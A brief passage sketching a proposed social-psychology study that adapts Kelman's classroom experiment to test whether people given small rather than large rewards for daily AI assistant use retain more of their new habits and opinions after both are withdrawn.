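Researchers could adapt Kelman's classroom experiment to find out. They could offer some people a small reward for using an AI assistant every day and others a reward too large to refuse, then take away both the assistant and the money. If willingness makes change last, the people with the small reward should keep more of their new habits and opinions, even if both groups used the assistant equally.
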